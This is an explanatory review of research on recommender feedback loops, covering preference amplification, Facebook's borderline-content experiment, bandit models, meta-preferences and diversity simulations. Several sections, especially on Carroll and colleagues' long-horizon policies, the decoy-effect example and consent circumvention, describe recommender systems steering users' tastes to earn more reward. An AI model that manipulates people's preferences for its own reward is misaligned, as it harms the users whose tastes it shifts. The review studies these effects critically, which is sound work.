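Interest diverges in this model because the researchers chose a rule under which, for half the items, nothing pulls it back. Some psychological evidence supports the reinforcing part of that rule. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) reviews evidence for the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. It cites research on advertising and audiovisual content in which each additional exposure raised liking by an average of 0.2 points on a seven-point scale.

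But liking does not seem to keep growing, at least for songs. *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 11 million interactions on the streaming service Deezer. Listeners' tendency to play a song rather than skip it peaked after about ten plays and then declined. An earlier Deezer study, *Ex2Vec* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2023), found a similar rise and fall for new releases that users had encountered at least 17 times. For songs with 5 to 16 exposures, interest fell from the start. Listeners can tire of a song without tiring of its genre, so this is stronger evidence against unlimited growth for single items than for categories.

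Occasional losses of interest are also enough to stop the divergence. Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems*, used the same click rule with only positive drifts, and gave interest in an item a probability q of resetting to a fresh random value at each step. Their formula then limits average interest to

(average δ) × (1/q − 1).

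With an average drift of 0.005, the limit is about 5 if interest resets once in 1,000 steps and about 0.5 if it resets once in 100. Random fluctuations that average zero slowed the growth of interest but did not stop it.

The claim that a recommender only affects the speed of change also depends on the model. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, studied a reader whose opinion o lies between −1 and 1 and who never entirely lets go of her initial opinion o₀. After each article, her opinion becomes

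αo₀ + βo + γp,

where p is +1 or −1 depending on the side the article takes, and the three weights add up to 1. She is more likely to click articles she agrees with. The recommender shows whichever side has the better click record, except for a share ε of the time, when it shows the other. On average, her opinion settles at a distance of

γ(1 − 2ε) / (α + γ)

from where random recommendations would have left it. With α = γ = 0.15 and ε = 0.05, this distance is 0.45. A reader who starts at 0.3 would end up near 0.15 under random recommendations. With the click-driven recommender she ends up near 0.6 or, if early clicks happen to favor the other side, near −0.3. The shift is finite, and it disappears when recommendations are random, so here the recommender is responsible for all of it. More randomness reduces both the shift and the click rate.

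Jiang and colleagues also assume that items are independent, so that watching football has no effect on interest in basketball. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) instead describes users and items by shared attributes. Recommending an item moves the user's preferences toward it if she likes it and away from it if she dislikes it, so her response to similar items changes too, even if she has never seen them. Adding new items would then offer little protection against the feedback loop if they resembled the old ones. The DeepMind model also has only one user, so it leaves out collaborative filtering, in which one person's clicks affect what others see. A later model from Facebook includes collaborative filtering.

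Researchers cannot directly observe users' interests, as this model defines them, only their clicks, ratings or viewing. In the conference version of the paper, Jiang and colleagues report applying their models to the MovieLens film ratings, where an earlier study had found that the range of films users watched narrowed over time. The results were inconclusive and depended on which observable measure they used to represent interest.

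## Facebook's model of preference amplification and its live test

In the DeepMind model, where interests shift with every click, the system can't use a user's liking for one cat video to predict whether they'll like another. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, built a model closer to a working recommender by having similar items share features, and added a live experiment at Facebook. They use "preference amplification" to mean a user's interests narrowing toward the content the system recommends. They proved that their simulated user and recommender never settle into a stable balance, and took this as a sign of amplification.

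### Scores, samples and drift

The system uses matrix factorization, with a list of numbers x for each item's features, such as its genre, length and language, and a list u for how much the user seems to value each one. The item lists never change. An item's score is

s = u·x = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + … ,

and the system predicts that she will like the item with probability σ(s), where σ is the sigmoid function. The item vectors may come from other people's past ratings, but they stay fixed once the process starts, so users in this model do not influence one another.

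The system picks items at random, with higher scores making an item likelier. It uses the softmax rule, which shows item x with probability

f(x) = e^(βs) / (the sum of e^(βs) over all items).

The system nearly always shows the top-scoring item when β is large and picks almost evenly among the items when β is close to 0.

The user's true probability of liking the item, π, differs from the prediction:

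π = σ(s) + γ·α·r(s), where r(z) = K·z·e^(−z²).

Here r is the drift function, and the constant K, about 2.33, keeps r between −1 and 1. Because r has the same sign as the score, the user likes her favorites a little more than the system predicts and dislikes the rest a little more. The drift peaks at a score of about 0.71 and then fades, because people with firm opinions seldom change them. The user's sensitivity, γ, lies between 0 and 1. The factor α equals 1 − σ(s) for positive scores and σ(s) for negative ones, which keeps π a valid probability.

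After each response, the system adjusts u by gradient descent, a standard method that changes a model's numbers in small steps to reduce its error. On average, the adjustment is

new u = u + η × (the sum of f(x)·(π − σ(s))·x over all items),

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. An item pulls harder on the user vector the more often the system shows it and the more the prediction missed.

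### One update in two dimensions

Suppose the two features are comedy and horror, and the system has one pure example of each, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The user vector is (0.5, −0.2), with β = 1, γ = 0.5 and η = 1.

| | Comedy | Horror |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Predicted chance that she likes it | 62% | 45% |
| True chance | 79% | 35% |
| Chance that the system shows it | 67% | 33% |
| Average change in score | +0.115 | −0.033 |
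| True chance after the update | 82% | 33% |

The user vector moves to about (0.61, −0.23), and its length grows from 0.54 to 0.66. If her tastes had been fixed at 79% and 35%, the system's estimates would have reached those values and stopped changing. In this model her tastes change too, because the formula for π starts from the new score, so the system keeps adjusting its estimates to match them.

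### What the lemmas prove

If the item vectors span all the dimensions, u = 0 is the only fixed point, meaning the only user vector that the average update leaves unchanged (first lemma). A user at zero likes each item with probability 50%. From any other starting point, the user vector gets longer at every step, so it never reaches zero (second lemma).

Each item changes u by a positive multiple of s·x. The dot product of that change with u is a positive multiple of s², which cannot be negative, so the total change always points at least partly in the direction u already points.

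A longer vector also narrows what the user sees, because doubling every score has the same effect on the softmax rule as doubling β. In the example, doubling the scores would raise comedy's share of showings from 67% to 80%.

With a constant learning rate, the length grows without limit, but soon very slowly. If the system always showed this user the comedy, raising the score from 3.0 to 3.1 would take about 7,000 showings, and at 3.0 she already likes it at least 95% of the time.

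A user's vector can grow while some of her tastes weaken. A third lemma states that every taste gets stronger if engineers first transform the item vectors so that their features are uncorrelated, but the printed proof relies on a step that fails when there are more items than features, as on any real platform. For example, three items spaced evenly around a circle, at (0.82, 0), (−0.41, 0.71) and (−0.41, −0.71), meet the lemma's condition up to rounding. A user at (0.02, 1) slightly likes the first item, with a score of 0.016. With the same settings as before, one average update lowers that score to −0.006, because the system mostly shows her the second item, which she likes much more, and learning about that item lowers her score for the first.

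The bigger gap is between the user's taste and the system's estimate of it, u, which is what the lemmas describe. The lemmas apply to her taste only through the definition of a sensitive user, which makes π depend only on the current score. If engineers froze the system and it showed her comedies a thousand more times, her true chance of liking them would stay at 79%. In the DeepMind model, a frozen system would still change her interests, because each showing changes them directly. In the Facebook model, taste follows the estimate by assumption, so the model cannot show that retraining changes taste. An engineer also couldn't infer amplification from a user vector that lengthens in real logs, because the vector also lengthens when a system gradually learns of a strong taste the user had all along.

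### Simulations and remedies

Kalimeris and colleagues ran the model with 15 features on two artificial catalogs of 100,000 items and on two real datasets, MovieLens film ratings and Yahoo song ratings. They took the 50 users with the most ratings from each real dataset. They used the ratings only to set the starting vectors, and the drift rule generated every later response.

In all four settings, the user vector kept growing. The average predicted chance of a positive response moved toward 1 for items with positive scores and toward 0 for the rest. The 5% of items that best matched the user's starting vector came to make up most of the recommendations, and this happened sooner when β was high. The researchers also replaced the average update with a noisier one based on 30 recommendations per step. Tastes still moved to the extremes, but the narrowing of recommendations was less evident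 and varied widely between runs.

One of the artificial catalogs contained some "problematic" items, and the researchers tried two remedies on users who leaned toward them. Cutting these items from 1% of the catalog to 0.1% didn't stop the system from showing such users more and more of those that remained. Ordinary items with similar features acted as a "bridge" to the problematic ones. The other remedy was to lower the learning rate over time, which slowed both the growth of the vector and the narrowing. This result is close to automatic, because taste in the model is a function of the system's estimate, so revising the estimate more slowly also slows the change in taste.

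### The experiment on Facebook's video recommender

The researchers could not feasibly change the learning rate of a recommender in production, so they used a blunter method for the live test. Facebook had a classifier that estimated whether a video contained borderline nudity, which its rules allowed. The researchers selected users for whom such videos made up, on average, more than 25% of what they saw over a week. For the treatment group, the system multiplied the ranking scores of borderline videos by 0.1. The test lasted three weeks, with 37,000 users in each group.

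Both groups saw about the same amount of borderline content at the start. The treatment group then saw progressively less, and the difference was statistically significant. Its members' overall interaction with content, including likes and comments, rose by "up to 2%". The paper reports no confidence interval for the gain and doesn't explain whether "up to" refers to the best day, the best metric or something else. Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2021) give the figure as +2% in *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?*, a summary for Facebook's research site.

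A better feed can produce a gain of this size without any change in the user's taste. Suppose a user interacts with 4% of borderline videos and 5% of other videos, and neither rate changes. If 25 of every 100 videos she sees are borderline, she interacts with 4.75 on average. If the system replaces 10 of the borderline videos with other videos, she interacts with 4.85, which is 2% more. Luo and colleagues explain the effect of the celebrity bedtime clips in much the same way.

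To measure taste, the researchers would have had to show both groups the same videos after the three weeks and compare their responses. They report no such comparison. The experiment therefore shows that the recommender was giving these users more borderline content than was good for engagement, but not that it had made them like it.

If Facebook chose between the two versions by total interactions, the gain would lead it to keep the one that showed less borderline content. Modelers often assume the opposite, that a change of this kind lowers engagement. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) studied the kind of feedback loop that drove opinions apart in the simulation by Pagan and colleagues, with opinions on a scale from 0 to 1. Showing random content in a share ε of cases reduced both polarization and engagement. But engagement fell because they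 assumed, as a simplification they acknowledge, that it depends only on how closely content matches opinion. The two groups of users also remain far apart. At ε = 0.2, a user who stays in the upper half averages about 0.9 in the long run, and one who stays in the lower half averages about 0.1.

### The same user under three policies

Sarah Dean and Jamie Morgenstern, in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, kept the rule for how users change and varied what the system shows. They represent the user's preferences by an arrow p of length 1 and each item by another, q. Her rating of an item is p·q, the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, which runs from −1 to 1. Each recommendation replaces p with

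p + η(p·q)q,

rescaled to length 1, where η now measures how easily she changes. She turns toward items she likes and away from items she dislikes.

If the system keeps showing a user an item she likes, the tangent of the angle between her and the item shrinks by a factor of 1 + η each time. A user who starts 60 degrees away rates the item 0.5. With η = 0.1, she is about 14 degrees away after 20 showings and rates it 0.97.

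What happens to a whole population depends on the policy:

- **Everyone gets the same item.** Users polarize. Two people who start 80 and 100 degrees from the item differ only slightly, but the first ends up aligned with it and the second ends up pointing the opposite way.
- **Each user gets the closest item.** Users don't split into two camps, but everyone near a given item converges on it, so small differences between neighbors disappear. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse.
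- **Each user gets a random mix designed around her.** Her preferences can stay roughly where they began. If two items lie 30 degrees to either side of her, showing each half the time makes their pulls cancel.

Keeping a user's preferences fixed can mean lower ratings. The user in the last case keeps rating both items at about 0.87, whereas her rating would have climbed toward 1 if the system had picked one item and stuck with it. The system also has to know her original preferences. Dean and Morgenstern show that noise-free ratings can reveal them, at least locally, if the recommended items cover every dimension, but they leave the noisy case open. Their guarantee also assumes that recommendations affect users less over time. If η is constant, each new item keeps shifting her preferences.

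Because users adapt to whatever they like, a system needs almost no information about them to maximize ratings. For the user who started at 60 degrees, total ratings over an unlimited number of showings fall only about 4.5 short of a perfect 1 every time, so choosing items better could add no more than that. In this model, the user's taste shifts a lot, but a recommender that plans for the long term would gain very little over one that simply repeats an item the user likes.

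### A bandit that takes tastes to be fixed

Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, studied a bandit that learns a user's tastes on the assumption that they never change. In their model, her tastes move a little toward every item the bandit shows, whether she likes it or not, and these steps shrink over time. The bandit uses the softmax rule with a parameter *a* in place of β, so a low *a* means more exploration.

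The simplest case has two unrelated items. Let z be the user's taste for the first minus her taste for the second. In the long run, z must satisfy

z = tanh(az/2),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. If a is 2 or less, the only solution is z = 0, and every user ends up exactly in the middle, wherever she began. At a = 3 there are also solutions near 0.86 and −0.86, where the bandit shows one of the items 93% of the time. Which one it favors depends on the user's early leanings and on chance. In a simulation with three items, three users with different starting tastes all reached the same point when a was 7 and went to different points when a was 8.

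Exploration therefore keeps users from splitting into camps by pulling all their preferences toward the average of the catalog. In the model by Rossi and colleagues, readers' initial opinions continue to influence them, which prevents their opinions from fully converging.

Lankireddy and colleagues also state that every balance point is stable, meaning that a user who starts near one settles there. Their proof drops nonzero terms, and the two-item case contradicts the result. At a = 3 the middle is still a balance point, but a user who starts slightly to either side of it moves further away.

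When several users share the bandit, how their tastes change also depends on how well the system can tell them apart. In a simulation of three users, two looked almost identical to the system. When one of the pair made only 2% of visits, the bandit had too little data to separate them, and her tastes converged on those of the frequent visitor. When she made 49% of visits, the bandit learned the difference and the two ended up with different tastes. The Princeton simulation showed a similar convergence in what people consumed, whereas this one shows it in their tastes.

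In the one-user model, the bandit's estimate matches the user's taste wherever the two settle. The bandit wrongly assumes throughout that tastes are fixed, but by the end the user's taste has stopped changing and the predictions are right. Testing a recommender's accuracy therefore can't show whether it learned what its users already wanted or whether they came to want what it showed them.

All these users respond by a set rule and never choose to click less. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models users who can change how much they click. Users who kept clicking at a fixed rate ended up with opinions distributed much like the recommendations, while those who clicked less and less largely kept their original opinions. The platform earned the most from users who kept clicking, because they consumed the most.

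## Short-sighted and long-horizon recommenders tried on the same simulated users

Unlike the models discussed so far, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares a myopic recommender with one trained to plan ahead. Carroll and colleagues trained two policies, or rules for choosing what to show, with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm on the same simulated users. They changed only the discount factor γ, which was 0 for the myopic policy and 0.99 for the long-horizon one. Both policies moved users' preferences toward the same region, but the long-horizon policy did so much more strongly. Stuart Russell, who made the claim about predictable users, is one of the paper's four authors.

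### Users who adopt convenient tastes

The user's tastes are a direction on a circle, and so is each item. As in Dean and Morgenstern's model, an item's value to her is the cosine of the angle between the two. At each step the recommender shows a feed and she picks exactly one item, with probability proportional to

(the item's share of the feed) × e^(β × value).

Users choose by the same softmax rule, weighted by the feed, so a larger β makes their choices less random. Carroll and colleagues made β depend on the user's tastes, with peaks of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°, so users whose tastes are at 270° are the most predictable.

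The recommender's reward is the value of the item the simulated user picks, judged by her tastes at that moment. She always picks one item, so the number of clicks can't change, but predictable users pick items that suit them better and so produce more reward. The simulation therefore assumes Russell's premise that predictable users are worth more. The researchers say they chose a setup in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change preferences.

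The user's internal state consists of her tastes and her expectations about future feeds. After each feed, she expects the next one to contain even more of whatever was most common. She then adopts new tastes by a rule adapted from an economic theory of Bernheim and colleagues, in which people partly choose their preferences. For each possible set of tastes, she considers what she would pick from the feed she expects, and scores it as

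0.9 × (value by her present tastes) + 0.1 × (value by the new tastes).

Higher-scoring tastes are more likely to become her next ones.

Users start at around 130°. Suppose one of them expects an even mix of everything. If her tastes moved to 80°, her picks would have an average value of about 0.45 by her new tastes and 0.29 by her present ones, for a score of 0.30. If they moved to 270°, her picks would average 0.86 by her new tastes but −0.66 by her present ones, for a score of −0.51. She is therefore much more likely to move to 80° than to 270°.

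A narrow feed changes this. In the extreme case, she expects only items at 240°, so she would pick one whatever tastes she adopted. The first part of the score is then the same for every option, and her old tastes don't affect the outcome even though they have nine-tenths of the weight. Only the second part can differ, and it is highest if she comes to like items at 240°.

### Predicting shifts before deployment

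A company can't observe its users' tastes, or test a harmful policy on them to learn its effects. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on simulated logs of feeds and picks, without access to the users' tastes or the rule by which they change. Given a user's history, the network outputs a probability distribution over her next tastes. The researchers combine this distribution with the choice rule to predict her next pick, and adjust the network until its predictions fit the picks in the log.

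To test a new policy, the researchers let it choose a feed. They then draw the simulated user's pick from the network's predictions, add the feed and the pick to the history, and repeat. They average many such runs to forecast how users' tastes would change under that policy.

The network predicted the tastes of users it had not seen about as well as exact inference that used the true rule for how tastes change. Its accuracy held up when the researchers gave it a moderately wrong rule for how users choose, but fell with larger errors. It was somewhat worse at estimating how past users would have developed under a different policy. The network also reproduced the drift of 1,000 users under a random recommender, but half of its training data came from a system that showed an even mix 80% of the time, and a real platform's logs would rarely contain so much nearly random data.

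### Comparing users with a random feed

Next, the researchers needed a standard for judging shifts. Penalizing every change would reward a system for keeping people's tastes fixed. They preferred to compare against "natural" shifts, ideally those of a user who could see and consider all available content. No such user exists, so they approximated natural shifts with those that would occur under a random recommender. They called these shifts "safe", meaning that they trusted them not to be particularly problematic.

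Let xₜ be the item the user picks at step t under the policy being tested, uₜ her tastes at that step, and vₜ the tastes she would have had under the baseline. The distance from the baseline is the expected value of

(x₁·u₁ − x₁·v₁) + (x₂·u₂ − x₂·v₂) + … .

Each term compares how much a user values her pick with how much she would have valued it had her tastes followed the baseline. Suppose a policy has moved her tastes from 130° to 210°, and she picks an item at 210°. Her natural tastes, the ones a random feed would have produced, are at 90°. The item is worth 1 by her current tastes, 0.17 by her initial tastes and −0.5 by her natural tastes, so this step adds 0.83 to the distance from her initial tastes and 1.5 to the distance from her natural ones. If the policy had left her tastes at 130° and she had picked an item there, the item would still be worth 1 to her, but the step would add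 0 to the first distance and 0.23 to the second.

The formula can miss a shift in tastes. Suppose the user whose tastes moved from 130° to 210° picks an item at 170°. The item is halfway between the two, so her current and initial tastes value it equally, and the formula gives a distance of zero from her initial tastes even though they moved 80 degrees.

### What the two policies did

Under the random recommender, users' tastes stayed fairly spread out and drifted toward 80°. Both trained policies instead pushed tastes toward the more predictable region at 270°, and the long-horizon policy concentrated them there much more than the myopic policy did.

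The table gives the total value of the items users picked, averaged over 1,000 runs. The last column shows results for a long-horizon policy that Carroll and colleagues penalized for both distances.

| Value of the picks, judged by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Penalized long-horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural tastes | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
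| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The paper's headline figures come from the bottom row, where the long-horizon policy scored 35% worse than the myopic one, and the myopic one scored 40% worse than the penalized one. These percentages don't measure how far tastes moved, because the sum in that row also includes ordinary engagement. Subtracting the third row from the first gives the distance from natural tastes. It is 0.7 for the penalized policy, 3.7 for the myopic one and 8.6 for the long-horizon one, so planning ahead more than doubled the shift.

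The penalized policy predictably scored best, because the researchers trained it to maximize the same sum they used to score it. They describe its loss of engagement as slight, but engagement, measured by users' tastes at the time, was 30% lower than under the unpenalized long-horizon policy. It was only 8% lower than under the myopic policy, which is the more relevant comparison for a company whose current system is myopic.

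These scores use the true tastes of the simulated users. Scores based on the network's estimates still ranked each penalized policy above its unpenalized counterpart, but they were too high for the policies that shifted users most. The long-horizon policy's estimated sum was 8.91, compared with a true sum of 6.33. For a long-horizon policy trained entirely on users simulated by the network, the estimate was 7.17 and the true sum was 3.36.

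Companies could use learned user models to train recommenders as well as to audit them. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a recommender with a simulator that predicts engagement from a user's history. When the researchers changed past five-star ratings to one star, the predicted engagement with a related item changed too. The trained agent earned the highest total reward in a long-run test, but the simulator assigned that reward. The paper describes the simulator as a useful proxy and "not an oracle for deterministic human behavior".

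### Why the myopic policy pushes the same way

With γ at 0, the myopic policy had no incentive to steer users' future tastes. Carroll and colleagues don't isolate why it still moved them toward 270°, but the rule for how tastes change may explain it. Both policies chose among six feeds, each concentrated on one part of the circle. A concentrated feed makes users less attached to their old tastes, even if the policy picked it only because it suits them now. Some users then develop tastes near 270°, partly by chance. The items they choose there suit them very well, so they have little reason to change again, and the myopic policy keeps supplying what they have come to like.

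In the two-topic example at the start, the greedy system only strengthened a preference the user already had. Here it moved users' preferences away from both where they began and where they would have drifted under a random feed. It did this without retraining, since both policies stayed fixed once trained.

A myopic system can benefit from influencing users if the benefit is immediate. *Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu et al., 2022) gives an example based on the decoy effect, in which an inferior option makes a similar one look better. A simulated traveler prefers a fast, expensive trip to a slow, cheap one. If the list starts with the slow trip, followed by one that is both slower and more expensive, the slow trip becomes more attractive. Compared with a list that puts the fast trip first, total clicks rise by 3%, while the fast trip's share of them falls from 50% to 24%. (Part of that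 fall comes from moving the fast trip to third place, where the traveler looks only 60% of the time.) A myopic recommender that considers the whole list can learn to do this because the gain comes in the same round, and the traveler's underlying tastes need not change.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about clickbait in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Clickbait gets more clicks now but makes users distrust later recommendations, so a system that counts only the next click always recommends it, while one with a longer horizon would not. They also note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

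In their other main example, a longer horizon has the opposite effect. Bob dislikes conspiracy videos, so the first one he sees scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one scores +100. Showing him these videos raises the total score only if the system counts at least three steps. A longer horizon can therefore remove the reward for one kind of influence and create a reward for another.

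This seems to contradict Krueger and colleagues' view that myopic learners have no incentive to cause a shift, but the two papers define incentives differently. In the 2024 paper, a goal creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best for that goal changes how the person's preferences develop. This can be true even when the change brings the system no reward. For Krueger and colleagues, an incentive is a reward that the system gets *through* the shift, so the myopic policy in the 2022 simulation changes tastes without an incentive to do so. A slower process that selected between the two policies by total engagement would create such an incentive, because the long-horizon policy gets 31% more.

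### Where the gains from planning come from

A long-horizon system can beat a myopic one without changing anyone's tastes. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user, who stay only as long as they like what they see. The first type likes category 1 with probability 0.95 and the second with probability 0.10. For category 2, the probabilities are 0.79 and 0.81. A myopic recommender shows category 2, because on average 80% of users like it. The expected number of liked items per user is

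0.5 × 0.79/0.21 + 0.5 × 0.81/0.19 ≈ 4.01.

Always showing category 1 instead gives

0.5 × 0.95/0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10/0.90 ≈ 9.55.

The better long-run policy drives away most of the second type after one item and keeps the first type for a long time. This changes the makeup of the user base without changing any user's tastes.

The same ambiguity affects another experiment by Zhu and colleagues. Their simulated users have interests in ten topics and limited time, which poor documents use up faster. A "planner" picks documents from the topics expected to get the most clicks over the whole visit, while an "unbiased" recommender always follows the user's initial interests. The researchers also trained two neural networks to predict clicks, using equal amounts of data from the two systems. The last column of the table compares each user's ranking of her favorite documents before and after 20 rounds,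 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common).

| Recommender | Click rate | Share of clicks on initial favorites | Change in favorites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.363 | 67% | 0.002 |
| Click predictor | 0.373 | 53% | 0.007 |
| Click predictor that tracks recent clicks | 0.383 | 32% | 0.014 |
| Planner | 0.386 | 28% | 0.020 |

The planner's click rate was lower for the first nine rounds and higher after that. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the planner actively changing users' preferences to get more clicks. But users' favorites changed very little under any of the systems. Better documents also keep users from running out of time, and the researchers count users who have left as not clicking, so much of the planner's advantage could come from keeping users longer, as in the churn example.

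The two click predictors matter more for the retraining loop. Neither plans ahead, yet their results fell between those of the systems that supplied their training data, and the predictor that tracks recent clicks came close to the planner. This test has no predictor trained only on unbiased data, so it can't show how much of the resemblance comes from the planner's logs. But when Zhu and colleagues varied the mix of training data in other experiments, the models' results generally moved toward those of whichever system supplied more of it. A myopic model trained on a long-horizon predecessor's logs might therefore reproduce some of the predecessor's effects.

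The last test simulated users with a model fitted to logs from the game company NetEase. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximize clicks changed users' favorites by 0.77 on the same scale. The unbiased recommender, which always ranked items by users' initial preferences, changed them by 0.65, so most of the measured change occurred even when recommendations followed what users first wanted. The paper concludes that "real users can be manipulated", but the users in this test were simulated, and later measurements on live platforms are better evidence.

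### Is a random feed neutral, and would users mind?

A random recommender removes the system's choice of what to show, but it still exposes people to whatever the catalog contains. In the model by Lankireddy and colleagues, where users move toward everything they see, a random feed pulls everyone toward the catalog's average. If earlier recommendations have shaped what creators produce, a random sample of their work also reflects that influence. A company can usefully compare its system with random selection, but the comparison doesn't show what users would be like if left alone.

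Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object to any baseline of this kind. They approve of penalizing the wrong kind of shift, but argue that only users' meta-preferences, their preferences about their own preferences, can show which shifts are wrong. For example, one of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so a recommender that changed this taste would be helpful, however unnatural the shift. Someone may also enjoy a film and wish that she didn't. People may care how their tastes change, too, and welcome learning something new but resent manipulation that leads to the same result.

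As a remedy, Ashton and Franklin propose that a system predict how a recommendation would change a user and ask for her consent first, much as viewers get content warnings from film ratings. This would require forecasts like those of Carroll and colleagues, but for single recommendations. They concede that a recommender might get around the consent requirement by changing the meta-preferences themselves. They consider these more stable than ordinary preferences, but don't settle how easily a system could change them.

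Clicks are a poor guide to meta-preferences, because someone who is glad to like celebrity gossip and someone who is ashamed of liking it may click the same headlines. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that behavioral data cannot reveal such preferences at all, and that a recommender meant to respect them would almost have to ask users directly. The first claim may be slightly too strong. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to protect their original opinions. They are better off doing this when their opinions would otherwise drift far enough, even though they consume less. If real users behave like this, their meta-preferences do affect the logs, but a system trained on clicks would treat the ignored recommendations only as a lack of interest.

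Asking users what they want doesn't settle the matter either, because the answer may depend on when the system asks. Before Bob sees any conspiracy videos, he wants never to see them, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. Afterwards he always wants to see them, even if he stops being one. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences a system should serve, and find that each either permits harmful influence or is too cautious to be practical. Serving a person's natural preferences, the ones he has without the system's influence, can also fail. In their example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it, so a system guided by his natural preferences would push him into poetry and make him miserable. The most cautious of the eight rules allows a policy only if every version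 of the person prefers it to having no system, which in Bob's case leaves doing nothing as the only option.

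## How assumptions about users decide what simulations find: shopping and music data re-examined

A simulation can represent a world without a recommender by using a random feed, or by letting simulated users choose for themselves some of the time, as people do when they find things through habit, friends or search. *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, by Gabriele Barlacchi, Margherita Lalli and colleagues, uses the second method with real records of shopping and music listening. Its results depend heavily on what the simulated users do when they ignore the recommender.

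### Two datasets and an adoption rate

The shopping data are purchases made between 2018 and 2020 by 1,021 American Amazon customers who volunteered their data for research. The music data are the listening histories of 366 users of the music service Last.fm from 2006 to 2008. The items in both datasets are broad. The music items are 9,254 artists, and the 1,448 shopping items appear to be product categories, with names such as "coffee" and "electrical outlet".

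The researchers used the first six months of data to train and test each recommender. They then simulated two years of choices, retraining the recommender at the end of every month. On each simulated day, a user took exactly as many items as the real person took that day, so a recommender could change which items users took but could not raise sales or drive anyone away.

Each time a user chooses an item, she follows the recommender with probability η, the adoption rate. If she follows it, she picks from a list of 20 recommendations, favoring those with higher scores. Otherwise she chooses on her own. The researchers ran eight recommenders at adoption rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. The recommenders ranged from ItemKNN, which recommends items that tend to appear in the same people's histories, to neural networks such as SpectralCF, which looks for large-scale patterns in which users choose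 which items.

When a user chooses on her own, she picks from a set of candidates. Items that are popular with everyone make up 40% of the set, items she has often taken herself make up another 40%, and random items she has never taken make up the remaining 20%. She picks a candidate with probability proportional to e^(V/τ), where

V = c + G·log(1 + s) + λ/(1 + s) + noise.

Here s is the total number of times users have taken the item, and G is the Gini coefficient of her own past consumption, which is 0 if she has taken all her items equally often. The λ term gives rare items a small bonus. The researchers set τ from how quickly she tried new items in the initial data, and a higher τ makes her choices more random. The remaining term, c, is her average level of activity, which is the same for every item and so doesn't affect what she picks.

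The formula has no term for how much she likes a particular item. Her tastes enter only through the 40% of candidates that come from her own history. Popularity affects her choice more if her past consumption is uneven. If τ and G are both 0.5, and we ignore noise and the bonus for rare items, she is about 10 times as likely to choose an item that users have taken 1,000 times as one they have taken 100 times. If G rises to 0.6, she is about 16 times as likely to choose it.

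### The diversity paradox

Some studies find that recommenders make each person's consumption more varied but the population's consumption less varied. Researchers call this the diversity paradox, although the two changes are compatible. Suppose four shoppers each buy one coffee and three units of their favorite product every month, and no two shoppers share a favorite. If a recommender persuades each of them to replace one unit of their favorite with a second coffee, each shopper's purchases become evenly split between two products, while coffee's share of all purchases rises from a quarter to half.

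| | Gini coefficient for each shopper | Gini coefficient across the five products |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| After | 0 | 0.30 |

Each shopper now divides her purchases evenly, but half of everything they buy is coffee.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, an earlier version of the work with 2,191 Amazon customers and seven recommenders. At the end of the simulation, the average individual Gini coefficient was 11% to 35% lower at an adoption rate of 1 than at a rate of 0, depending on the recommender, while purchases across the population were more concentrated under most of them. Nearly all of the individual change occurred among medium and heavy buyers, perhaps because the models had too little data on light buyers to recommend anything useful to them.

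In the 2026 simulation, the same comparison gave a milder result for individual Amazon customers and a stronger one for Last.fm listeners, whose consumption became much more even as the adoption rate rose. Overall demand on Amazon generally became more concentrated. Under SpectralCF, the collective Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 at an adoption rate of 0 to 0.95 at a rate of 1. In a sample of products from that simulation, coffee sold 36% more at a rate of 0.8 than at 0.2, while every other product sold less. The average overlap between two customers' purchases more than doubled under SpectralCF and two other models. The collective measures changed much less on Last.fm.

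### What happens when nobody follows the recommender

The researchers then followed each simulation from month to month. Individual diversity fell steadily at every adoption rate, and they concluded that the gains in the earlier comparison were "illusory".

But the rates they tested include 0, at which users never follow a recommendation, so the recommender cannot have caused the decline there. At higher rates, users' consumption started out more diverse, and its diversity then declined along a similar path. Most of the decline therefore needs an explanation that doesn't depend on the recommender.

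The rule for users' own choices also creates a feedback loop, through habit and popularity. Every month the simulation updates the list of popular items and each user's list of past favorites, and it draws 80% of her next candidates from those lists. If a user's consumption becomes more uneven, G rises and popular items attract her more strongly, which can make her consumption more uneven still.

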